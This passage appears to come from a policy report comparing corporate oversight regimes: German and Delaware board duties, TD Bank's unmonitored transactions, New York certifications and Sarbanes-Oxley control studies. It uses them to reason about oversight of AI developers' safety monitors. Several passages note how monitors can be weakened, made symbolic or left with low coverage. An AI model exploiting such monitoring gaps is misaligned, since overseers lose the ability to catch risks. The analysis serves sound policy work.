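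The system had a structural weakness that better documentation would not have fixed. According to Berger, a management board could keep unwelcome risks out of the system or set the estimates as it liked, and the system routinely missed risks that the board itself created, including fraud by board members. The risk managers often knew about the defects, but they answered only to the management board and had no way to tell the supervisory board. A safety team at an AI developer would be in the same position if the chief executive were pressing for a risky launch.

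Berger cites analyses of Wirecard and two other insolvent companies that found serious defects in each company's early-warning system. At Wirecard, neither the system nor its annual audit stopped the fraud. Studies of failed companies can't show how often such systems work, because companies that spot a threat in time seldom become case studies. The audited duty to have such a system may well have prevented some collapses without anyone hearing about it.

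In May 2021 the Deutscher Bundestag responded with the *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität*, a law to strengthen the integrity of financial markets. It added section 91(3), which requires the management board of every listed company to set up an internal control system and a risk management system that are adequate and effective for its business and risks. The earlier duty covered only threats to the company's existence. The new law also lets the supervisory board's audit committee get information directly from the head of risk management. Berger and the other academics had wanted companies to need the supervisory board's consent to dismiss that person, but the legislature didn't adopt this.

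German law now requires an effective system, but the compulsory audit tests a narrower one. *Die Prüfung von Risikomanagementsystemen und die Defizite des IDW Prüfungsstandards 340* points out that an audit under PS 340 still covers section 91(2) and not the new duty.

Much of the reform aimed at outside scrutiny instead, evidently because the government didn't think another duty on the board would be enough. Germany had relied on a two-stage review of company accounts in which companies cooperated voluntarily. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität* (Bundesregierung, 2021), proposed letting the financial regulator, BaFin, question staff and auditors, demand documents from third parties, order forensic examinations and search premises, normally with a judge's approval. It also proposed that listed companies change auditors after ten years and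 that auditors face greater liability for their mistakes.

### Delaware's bad-faith standard

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has no statute like section 91. Its judges derived an oversight duty from directors' general duties to the company. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery reviewed the settlement of a shareholder suit against the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for reporting information to them, and that they would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to oversee the company.

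The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to put any reporting system in place, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring "red flags" (clear signs that something is wrong). In both cases, the plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

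Bad faith matters because Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. They can't exempt directors from liability for disloyalty, which under *Stone* includes bad-faith failures of oversight. Directors are therefore likely to escape damages for reading safety reports carelessly, but may have to pay them if they arranged never to receive any. German law is stricter because negligence is enough for liability, and managers must prove they took proper care if that is disputed.

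*Stone* also shows that a documented compliance program can help protect directors even if it fails. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won, partly because a consultant's report described a compliance department, staff training and regular reports to the board. The court did not treat the program's failure as evidence of bad faith. Fleischer, by contrast, takes the view that a clean opinion under PS 980, a voluntary German audit standard for compliance systems, would not release a director from liability. Which view prevails matters a lot for AI, because developers' directors will probably rely on their auditors' reports if anyone sues them.

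### Mission-critical risks and missing minutes

For more than a decade after *Stone*, these claims rarely got past a motion to dismiss. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. Blue Bell had food safety manuals and government inspections, but the complaint alleged that its board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it.

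The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. For a company that makes only ice cream, food safety is "mission critical", so central to the business that the board itself must try to monitor it. The factory's compliance with food safety regulations did not show that the directors had tried to monitor food safety themselves.

The plaintiffs learned what the board had failed to discuss by using section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect company records. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show some credible basis to suspect it, and can then read the minutes before suing. If a company hands over the minutes of every meeting and none mentions food safety, a judge deciding whether to dismiss the case can infer that the board never discussed it. The missing record is then evidence against the directors, whereas under most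 reporting rules outsiders have no evidence to use if a company records nothing.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and staff had no channel for bringing safety complaints to the directors. The court also accepted that the directors might have ignored a red flag, because they had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

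These rulings carry less weight than their fame suggests, because both courts decided only whether the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. Neither found the directors liable. A board can also respond by putting safety on every agenda for ten minutes, which would create a record of oversight without the oversight itself. Judges have accepted this kind of symbolic compliance in employment discrimination cases. Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025, so they can usually get formal board materials but will struggle to get the emails that might show whether the board discussed safety seriously.

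### How far courts go in judging a system

Courts have been fairly consistent in cases where boards had no system or ignored warnings, but much more reluctant to judge whether an existing system was any good. Shareholders sued SolarWinds's directors after hackers planted malicious code in the company's software and reached thousands of its customers. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, which didn't report to the full board about it for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. It found the reporting poor but saw no bad faith, and noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law.

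Courts have good reason for this restraint, because almost any monitoring system looks inadequate after a disaster and judges have no special skill in designing one. Boards might also insist on expensive controls of little value if every miss led to liability. But a detection process that misses 60% of the risks it is meant to catch could pass a Delaware court's review, as long as directors received reports from it and didn't ignore any obvious warning. The court in the Siemens case went further and criticized the lack of a contract register, though only after years of known bribery.

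Courts also act late. Neubürger had left Siemens more than seven years before the Munich court ruled against him, and the Boeing case followed hundreds of deaths. The 2007 judgment did not depend on a disaster, but it concerned missing documentation and did not establish whether a documented system would have worked. Fear of a lawsuit may still make directors behave better, though the judgments provide no measure of this effect.

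### Which AI developers these duties reach

Section 91 applies only to German stock corporations, which excludes the American companies that lead frontier AI. Delaware's oversight duty covers Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, which are all Delaware corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but these directors owe the same duty of loyalty. In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the oversight duty to officers, so a head of safety who hid a serious warning from the board could also be liable.

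SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Delaware precedents don't bind Texas courts. Since 2025, Texas has also let listed companies require anyone suing on the company's behalf to hold a minimum stake, set at up to 3% of the shares. A 3% minimum would exclude nearly every shareholder in a company as valuable as SpaceX.

For a company that sells little besides AI models, the risk that a model causes a catastrophe would probably count as mission critical. The argument is harder to make about Alphabet, which has many other businesses. No court has yet found a risk mission critical for an AI developer. The new state laws strengthen a possible claim because they make some safety failures illegal, whereas the SolarWinds plaintiffs had no violation of law to point to. California's SB 53 also requires quarterly reports to directors on concerns that staff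 raise through the anonymous channel. A shareholder who inspected the board's materials and found no record of those reports would have much the same evidence as the Blue Bell plaintiffs had.

Such a lawsuit belongs to the company, however, and any damages normally go to it. People injured by a model could bring the suit only if they owned shares, and even then they could recover only the company's losses. If shareholders profit from a risk that falls mainly on outsiders, they have little reason to inspect the board's minutes before anything goes wrong.

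## Penalty records: banks' transaction monitoring and New York's signed certifications

US banks must run programs that detect and report suspicious transactions. Examiners inspect these programs every year or so, whereas courts usually examine a company's detection system only after someone sues. Regulators have penalized banks for failures in their programs for decades, and the resulting orders are the longest enforcement record for any detection duty.

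### What banks must do and how examiners test it

The Bank Secrecy Act requires every US bank to maintain an anti-money-laundering program. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, enforces the act, and FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank describes the program's five parts:

- internal policies, procedures and controls
- a designated officer who runs the program day to day
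- training for the staff who need it
- customer due diligence, which means learning what each customer's activity should look like and watching for departures from it
- independent testing of all this

A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that transactions of $5,000 or more involve illegal funds, are meant to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or have no apparent lawful purpose. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not, and identify the person who carried them out. A bank can have "reason to suspect" something it never noticed, so failing to look is no defense. California's SB 53 is weaker on this point because its reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

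Large banks monitor transactions with software that applies rules called scenarios. One scenario might flag any personal account that receives more than $10,000 in wire transfers within five days. Each flag is an alert, which an analyst either closes or passes on for investigation and a possible report.

Examiners can test every stage of a bank's transaction monitoring. They compare the bank's products with the data that reaches the software to find transactions that no scenario covers. They also ask whether the bank has tested its thresholds. If a scenario flags transfers above $10,000, the bank can have investigators review a sample between $8,000 and $10,000. If many look suspicious, the threshold is too high, and the sample gives a rough estimate of the miss rate.

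Examiners count the alerts waiting for review and check how old they are. They also reread a sample of closed alerts to see whether the analysts' reasons were sound. But the federal examination manual tells them to focus on how the bank decides whether to file reports, and not to criticize it for failing to file a particular one unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

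Independent testing is a separate check. Internal auditors or an outside firm usually conduct the tests every 12 to 18 months, and examiners review their work.

### How TD Bank left most transactions unmonitored

TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate cash reports and to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), says parts of the program "appeared adequate on paper". TD had a qualified officer in charge, written policies and some working controls.

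TD Bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. From about 2011, the monitoring did not cover any domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the network that carries payroll and bill payments. It also left out most checks and transfers between TD accounts.

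In 2012, TD staff proposed monitoring scenarios for the clearinghouse transfers, but an executive rejected the proposal. Another employee raised the lack of monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. An internal assessment in 2017 correctly recorded that TD had no active monitoring of these transfers, but later assessments recorded the opposite. According to FinCEN, the error persisted because the bank never traced which types of transaction its software covered.

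In 2020 TD added the payment service Zelle to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers, whose thresholds were too high to monitor Zelle effectively. The scenarios flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 over 30 days. In 2021 TD's executives told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, that TD had scenario-based monitoring of Zelle.

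TD had also largely stopped testing its thresholds. In early 2018 prosecutors penalized another bank partly for abandoning such tests, and a senior TD compliance executive assured an oversight committee that TD ran them for every scenario. From 2018 through 2022, TD ran them for one of about 40 scenarios.

The reason seems to have been cost. TD expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year, and it spent less on its US program in 2021 than in 2018 while profits rose by about 26%. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review. The next year, when a senior executive called the lack of resources concerning, the head of the global program responded partly by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. Managers approved changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries only if the changes would produce no additional alerts. One manager called developing new scenarios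 "regrettable spend" unless TD absolutely had to do it.

TD chose an insensitive detector mainly to avoid paying people to read alerts, not to avoid fines for what they might find. An AI developer whose engineers have to review every flag from a monitor would also be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, even if it had nothing to hide.

### What the auditors and examiners missed

TD's internal auditors reported in 2018 that its transaction monitoring scenarios relied on an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020 they found that many reviews of scenarios were years overdue and that TD had no formal procedure for adding new scenarios, although the OCC had told it to develop one in 2013. A year later TD had fixed none of these problems, even though its boards had received the findings.

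But FinCEN says the auditors missed the largest gap because they did not properly test the coverage assessments. When they tested TD's process for assessing money-laundering risk, they checked only whether controls existed, not whether staff used them properly. An Illinois auditor could perform the same kind of procedural audit at an AI developer. At TD, the auditors accurately reported late reviews while most of the bank's payments went unmonitored. TD neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's account that go beyond its plea agreements.

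Employees saw the risks more clearly. In a 2021 chat, the program's lead technologist asked what "the bad guys" thought of TD, and a manager replied "easy target". Branch staff reported suspicions about associates of Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through TD, often by bringing large amounts of cash to the counter. A compliance manager told them to stop sending reports on these customers for six months because an investigation was already open. Some branch employees took such instructions to mean the activity was acceptable. Sze also gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

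The OCC examined TD throughout this period and criticized its monitoring technology more than once. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, TD told the OCC that it was developing scenarios for high-risk customers, but it never put them into use. In 2023 the bank tested replacement software and found that it would cover far more activity, $220 billion more a month by one estimate. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference but did not tell the regulators. TD began to deal with the gap only after one of its regulators learned of it. For more than a decade, regulators inspected the bank regularly and had access to its records, but failed to establish what share of its transactions it monitored.

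### The penalties and the monitors

TD agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and forfeit $452 million, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, the OCC one of $450 million and the Federal Reserve one of $123.5 million. After the agencies credited overlapping amounts, the total was about $3.1 billion, more than the 2023 net income of TD's American bank, which was $2.3 billion. The OCC also capped that bank's assets, which limits its growth until it fixes the program (OCC, 2024).

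Prosecutors reduced the criminal penalty by 20% because TD cooperated and had begun fixing its problems. TD had not reported itself, and it did not get the full reduction available because it was slow to disclose relevant concerns during the investigation.

Such large penalties were possible partly because of how the law counts violations. FinCEN can fine a bank up to $69,733 for each day it willfully lacks an adequate program, or about $25 million a year, plus an additional amount for each report it willfully fails to file. Willfulness here includes reckless disregard, so FinCEN need not prove that anyone knew the bank was breaking the law. California's $1 million maximum applies per violation, with no daily rate. If a court treated years of broken monitoring as one violation, the penalty would be trivial for a large AI developer.

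TD must also pay for outsiders to supervise its repairs. The plea agreement requires an independent compliance monitor for three years, and FinCEN's order requires one for four. TD proposes three candidates for the FinCEN monitorship, and FinCEN can choose one or reject them all. TD may not hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for two years after the work ends. Illinois, by contrast, does not require the state to approve an AI developer's choice of auditor.

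The monitor oversees a review of transactions going back to 2018, including those that never generated an alert. An outside consultant will identify the transactions TD should have reported and deliver the results by April 2027. The review is a substantive audit of the old system because it looks for what the system missed, but it is slow and expensive, and it comes long after the money has moved. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the repairs were still under way.

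Two former mid-level TD employees received prison sentences in July 2026 for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through the bank (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*).

HSBC's 2012 case was similar. Its American bank put Mexico in its lowest risk category and so left more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico unmonitored. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the bank. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor for five years, but it avoided a guilty plea through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets the agreement's terms. A federal appeals court later ruled that the public had no right to see the monitor's report. A monitor can therefore give a regulator an unusually detailed view of a company while everyone else learns little about whether the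 company's detection system now works.

### Why coverage is easier to prove than judgment

A bank's ledger records its total transactions, so the share that its software monitors can be calculated. Once prosecutors knew which types of transaction TD's software left out, they could add those transactions up and divide by the total. They didn't have to show that any analyst had made a bad decision, or that any particular unmonitored payment was criminal. The Mexican wires that HSBC excluded from monitoring could be counted in the same way.

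Other failures at TD were nearly as easy to establish. Anyone who compared the scenario's threshold with Zelle's transaction limit could see that the scenario would almost never produce an alert. The bank's own queue showed how many alerts were unread.

Bad judgment took more work to prove. FinCEN criticized TD's analysts for closing alerts about a group of supposed precious-metals companies when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels". The analysts assumed that trade within one industry was normal. To show that this was a poor rule, FinCEN had to review the alerts and the customers' wider activity, and law enforcement had already sent TD subpoenas about these customers. An examiner with only the alerts might have found the analysts' explanation plausible.

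Low coverage is good evidence that a monitoring system can't work, although many of TD's unmonitored payments carried little risk. A regulator can establish that coverage is low without being better than the company's staff at recognizing a crime. High coverage doesn't prove that a system works, because a bank could reach 100% by sending every payment through scenarios that never produce an alert. For an AI developer, the equivalent figure would be the share of agent sessions that its monitor reads. AI developers have no ledger like a bank's, so someone would need to count sessions independently of the monitor, perhaps from records of computing use.

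### Crying wolf

Penalties for missing suspicious activity can also make banks report too much. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In the model, a bank sees signs of money laundering that the government can't see and decides which transactions to report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate and fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering.

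Suppose a report costs $500 to file and a bank expects a $50,000 fine for each laundering transaction it doesn't report. The bank will file whenever it thinks the chance of laundering is above 1%. If the expected fine rises to $5 million, it will file whenever the chance is above 0.01%, a practice banks call defensive filing.

The extra reports can hide the useful ones. A bank might have 10,000 alerts, of which 100 involve real laundering, while the government can investigate only 500. If the bank reports its 500 most suspicious cases and 70 of them are real, the government finds all 70. If the bank reports all 10,000 and the government can't tell them apart, it finds about five. Reporting everything is then no more informative than reporting nothing. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, to make banks more selective. But if the fines fall too far, banks have little reason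 to monitor.

Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, along with more than 20 million cash reports. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports. These figures fit Takáts's model but don't prove it. Investigators can search the reports by name years later without contacting the bank, so the 4% understates how useful the reports are. Better search tools also weaken the model's assumption that the government can't sort the reports.

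The TD Bank case shows that defensive filing and weak detection can exist under the same law. Once a scenario produces an alert, closing it without filing a report creates a record that may later embarrass the bank, so filing is the safe choice. If no scenario examines a transaction, there is no alert and no decision to defend. A bank can therefore protect itself by reporting most of its alerts while examining very few of its transactions. Officials who judged a detection process by its number of reports would not notice how little the bank examines.

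Over-reporting is probably a smaller danger for AI because few companies are large enough to be covered. But New York's AI office has only begun to hire, and even a modest number of poorly explained incident reports could keep it busy.

### Federal regulators' change of approach

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves analysts time, but examiners need that documentation to judge closed alerts.

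FinCEN proposed a larger change on 7 April 2026, replacing a proposal from July 2024 (DLA Piper, 2026). The new proposal's stated aim is to judge programs by their effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance". Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established a program, regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious failures to implement it (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the program rules as proposals.

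The distinction between establishing and implementing a program resembles the one between design and operating effectiveness. Its effect depends heavily on how strictly regulators judge the design. TD's monitoring should fail on design, because even diligent analysts could not have made up for the transactions missing from it. Leaving higher risks inadequately covered would still count as a serious failure, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*.

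The proposal could make it harder for a regulator to act early in a case like TD's. Before anyone added up the unmonitored transactions, the visible signs were overdue reviews and a missing procedure. A regulator who had to show a "significant or systemic" failure before acting might have dismissed these as technicalities. Examiners who spend less time on minor paperwork could have more time to measure coverage, but the proposal helps only if they use the time that way.

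Bank regulators would also have to share proposed enforcement actions with FinCEN. FinCEN concluded only two anti-money-laundering actions in 2025, while other authorities concluded an estimated 35, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. In 2026, regulators fined American Express $350 million over systemic weaknesses at its banking unit, including alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*.

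### New York's signed certifications

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive AI developers' reports under the RAISE Act, makes companies sign a statement that their systems comply with its Part 504 rule. The rule has applied since 2017 to state-chartered banks, state-licensed branches of foreign banks, money transmitters and check cashers. It doesn't cover TD's American bank, which has a federal charter.

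Part 504 is unusually specific about monitoring. A company must identify every source of relevant data and make sure the data reaches the monitoring system complete and accurate. It must test the system from end to end, including how it codes transactions and whether the scenarios work as intended. These checks would have exposed TD's gap. If the company finds that something needs material improvement, it must document the problem and its plan to fix it.

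Every year by 15 April, the board or a senior officer must certify compliance, much as chief executives have certified financial reports since 2002. In its first draft, in 2015, the department threatened criminal penalties for officers who signed false certifications. It dropped that language from the final rule after the industry objected.

A certification gives the signer a reason to ask questions. It also gives the regulator a second violation to charge, because a false certificate is unlawful even if the underlying weakness has not yet hurt anyone. But it may only add paperwork if the signer collects signed assurances from subordinates and nobody tests them.

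The department's cybersecurity rule, Part 500, also requires an annual certification. The original form only let a company certify that it complied. A company with a known gap could sign anyway or miss the filing, and either choice broke the rule. Since amendments in November 2023, a company can instead acknowledge that it did not materially comply. It must identify each requirement it failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security both sign. A company that certifies compliance must have records that support the claim and keep them for five years.

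The new option lets a company admit violations but may not give it enough reason to. An acknowledgment gives the department a signed list of violations, and the rule doesn't guarantee immunity in return. The department does consider cooperation and good faith when it sets penalties, but a company with a serious gap still has to weigh an uncertain reduction in its penalty against the chance that nobody will find the gap.

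The department has treated improper certifications as violations in their own right. These settlements were among the first:

| Company | Date and penalty | What it had certified | What the department found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services | March 2021, $1.5 million | Cybersecurity compliance for 2019 | An unreported email breach and no adequate risk assessment |
| National Securities | April 2021, $3 million | Cybersecurity compliance for 2019 | Incomplete multi-factor authentication and unreported breaches |
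| First Unum and Paul Revere | May 2021, $1.8 million | Cybersecurity compliance for 2018 | Incomplete multi-factor authentication |
| Carnival | June 2022, $5 million | Cybersecurity compliance for 2018 to 2020 | Missing multi-factor authentication, a late breach report and poor training |
| Robinhood Crypto | August 2022, $30 million | Transaction monitoring and cybersecurity compliance for 2019 | An understaffed program that still monitored transactions by hand |

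Each penalty also covered other violations, so the amounts don't show the penalty for a false certification alone. Most of the contradictions were about facts an examiner can check, such as whether a company requires a second form of identification at login. It would be much harder to prove that an officer falsely certified that analysts used good judgment.

The department could also detect false certifications, because it licenses these companies and can examine them. A routine examination uncovered the breach at Residential Mortgage Services. The RAISE Act does not require certification. The new AI office might be able to add that requirement under its power to write rules, but without audits it would depend mainly on incident reports, employees and the attorney general's investigations to detect false certifications.

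## Statistical studies of control reports, planning duties and staff hotlines

New York's fines for false certifications cover only the companies the state caught, so they don't show how often such statements are wrong. Under federal securities law, thousands of listed companies have published yearly reports on their own controls since 2004. Researchers have compared this much larger set of reports with what came out later.

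### What executives and auditors must sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Four of its provisions concern a company's accounts and the internal controls behind them:

- Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have evaluated the company's controls and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.
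- Section 906 requires a further certification from the same two officers and makes a false one a crime. An officer who knows the report breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is willful.
- Under section 404(a), management assesses each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and publishes its conclusion.
- Under section 404(b), an independent auditor examines the same controls and publishes an attestation.

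Management can't call the controls effective if it knows of a material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. Suppose one employee can write and post ledger entries without anyone else's approval. The company may have a material weakness even if that employee has never posted a false entry, because the definition requires only a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error.

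Many smaller companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Many newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the exemption to most companies with annual revenue under $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) examines that change. These exemptions let researchers compare exempt companies with those that still need the attestation.

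### How many companies gave a warning

*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that had restated (corrected) their published accounts because of errors that stemmed from weak controls. Every company in the sample therefore had a weakness to disclose, but only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original accounts. The others had called their controls effective, mostly with their auditors' agreement, and the share reporting a weakness fell over time.

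Incentives seem to explain part of this. Rice and Weber found that companies with an existing weakness were less likely to report it if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report it if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or management had recently changed. New auditors and managers may have been more candid because they had no earlier clean report to contradict. These are correlations, and experiments that change how auditors are chosen and paid can test the role of money more directly.

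Control reports in general may miss fewer than two thirds of weaknesses, because looking only at companies that later restate can understate how many gave a warning. Suppose 1,000 companies have weak controls and half of them report it. Those that do usually fix the problem, so only 5% of them later restate, compared with 10% of those that don't report it. The restating companies would then include 25 that gave a warning and 50 that didn't. A researcher who saw only those 75 would find that a third gave a warning, when the true share was half.

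The bias could also run the other way. A company that admits a weakness may attract closer scrutiny, which makes its errors more likely to come out, and a weakness that nobody discovers appears in no sample. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement. Even so, most companies gave no warning in the cases where one would have been most useful to investors.

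Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu then asked whether companies were penalized for not reporting weaknesses in their controls. Their 2015 study, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, covered 659 companies that restated their financial results between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News (2015). Penalties were more likely for the companies that had reported their weaknesses. The researchers attribute this to executives being unable to plausibly deny knowing about a weakness they had disclosed.

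This is close to what Arlen and Kraakman's theory predicts, since a company's own findings became evidence against it. A more innocent explanation is that companies with the worst problems were both more likely to disclose them and more likely to deserve a penalty. But the study gives executives little reason to expect a harsher penalty for silence than for disclosure. In an American Accounting Association summary, the researchers call for stringent enforcement but concede that it will be difficult, because judging a control involves so much discretion. An AI developer that admitted in writing that its monitor was unreliable would face a similar risk if the monitor later missed something.

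### What an auditor's attestation adds

Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) reported that, among companies that claimed effective controls, those assessed only by management later restated their financial statements 46% more often than those with an auditor's attestation. Company size may explain some of this difference, because the companies without an attestation were mostly small, and small companies tend to have weaker accounting departments.

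*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) avoids this problem by comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold. In the first years of the act, American companies with a public float under $75 million could postpone section 404 altogether, and foreign companies under $700 million could postpone the attestation. Because a company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, the rule is probably the cause if audit fees or reported earnings jump at the threshold.

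Companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, as Congress wanted. An earlier draft of the study also found that their audit fees roughly doubled, according to the accounting consultancy Sequence Inc. On balance, complying reduced the market value of small companies.

Those estimates apply to companies near the threshold, and the effects could be quite different for a company worth a hundred times as much. The method also works best when companies can't choose which side of the threshold they fall on, but some seem to have kept their float below $75 million by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. A developer just below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws could have a similar incentive to stay there, though the leading developers passed it long ago. Market value is also a narrow measure because it leaves out benefits to people who don't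 own the shares, such as lenders who avoid a bad loan. In AI, most of the people whom a good control protects don't own shares in the developer.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what exempt companies gained and lost. The exemption saved them an estimated $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, based on how fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 on (FreeWritings.law, 2018). But some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective and so didn't repair them, which lowered operating performance by an estimated $719 million. Failing to disclose these weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

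The last two figures can't be added together to get the cost of the exemption, because the $935 million is mainly a transfer from investors who overpaid for shares in the meantime to the investors who sold them. The $719 million is closer to a true loss and is almost twice the fees saved, but it depends on an estimate of how many companies had weaknesses they didn't report. The $388 million in saved fees leaves out what companies would have spent on their own staff and software, which GAO says is hard to separate from other spending. The comparison therefore supports attestation, but less strongly than the raw figures suggest.

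Small companies have the best case for an exemption. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* found that, among companies with a market value under $75 million in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14% of revenue for those that filed control reports and 0.79% for those that didn't. Large frontier developers are too big for this argument to help them much.

Management's own assessment may also help even without an auditor. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* to control audits compares companies with a market value below $150 million. When the smallest of them first had to assess their own controls, without an auditor's attestation, their risk of a material misstatement fell more than it did at slightly larger companies that already had control audits. The smallest companies may have had more room to improve, but the result suggests that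 some managers hadn't examined their controls until the law required it.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that attestation leads companies to disclose more weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost for small companies. California's SB 53 does not require even the cheaper of the two checks, a yearly public conclusion from management about whether the company's controls work.

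### How often the auditors fall short

Sarbanes-Oxley also created an inspector of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Each year its staff choose a sample of finished audits, read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. In 2025 they reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

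The most serious finding is a Part I.A deficiency, named after the section of the inspection report that contains it. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that in these cases the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts, the controls or both without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, counts one restatement among the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the six largest American firms in 2025 (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). The deficiency rate therefore measures how often auditors gathered too little evidence, not how often they missed an error.

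| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
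| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

These rates probably overstate how many audits are deficient, because inspectors favor risky audits. At the firms they inspect every year, they choose about three quarters of the audits for their risk. In early estimates for 2024, 37% of the audits the PCAOB chose for risk had a Part I.A deficiency, compared with 19% of those it chose at random. The year before, the rates were almost the same, at 40% and 39%. Inspectors need a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, even though inspecting risky audits is a better use of their time.

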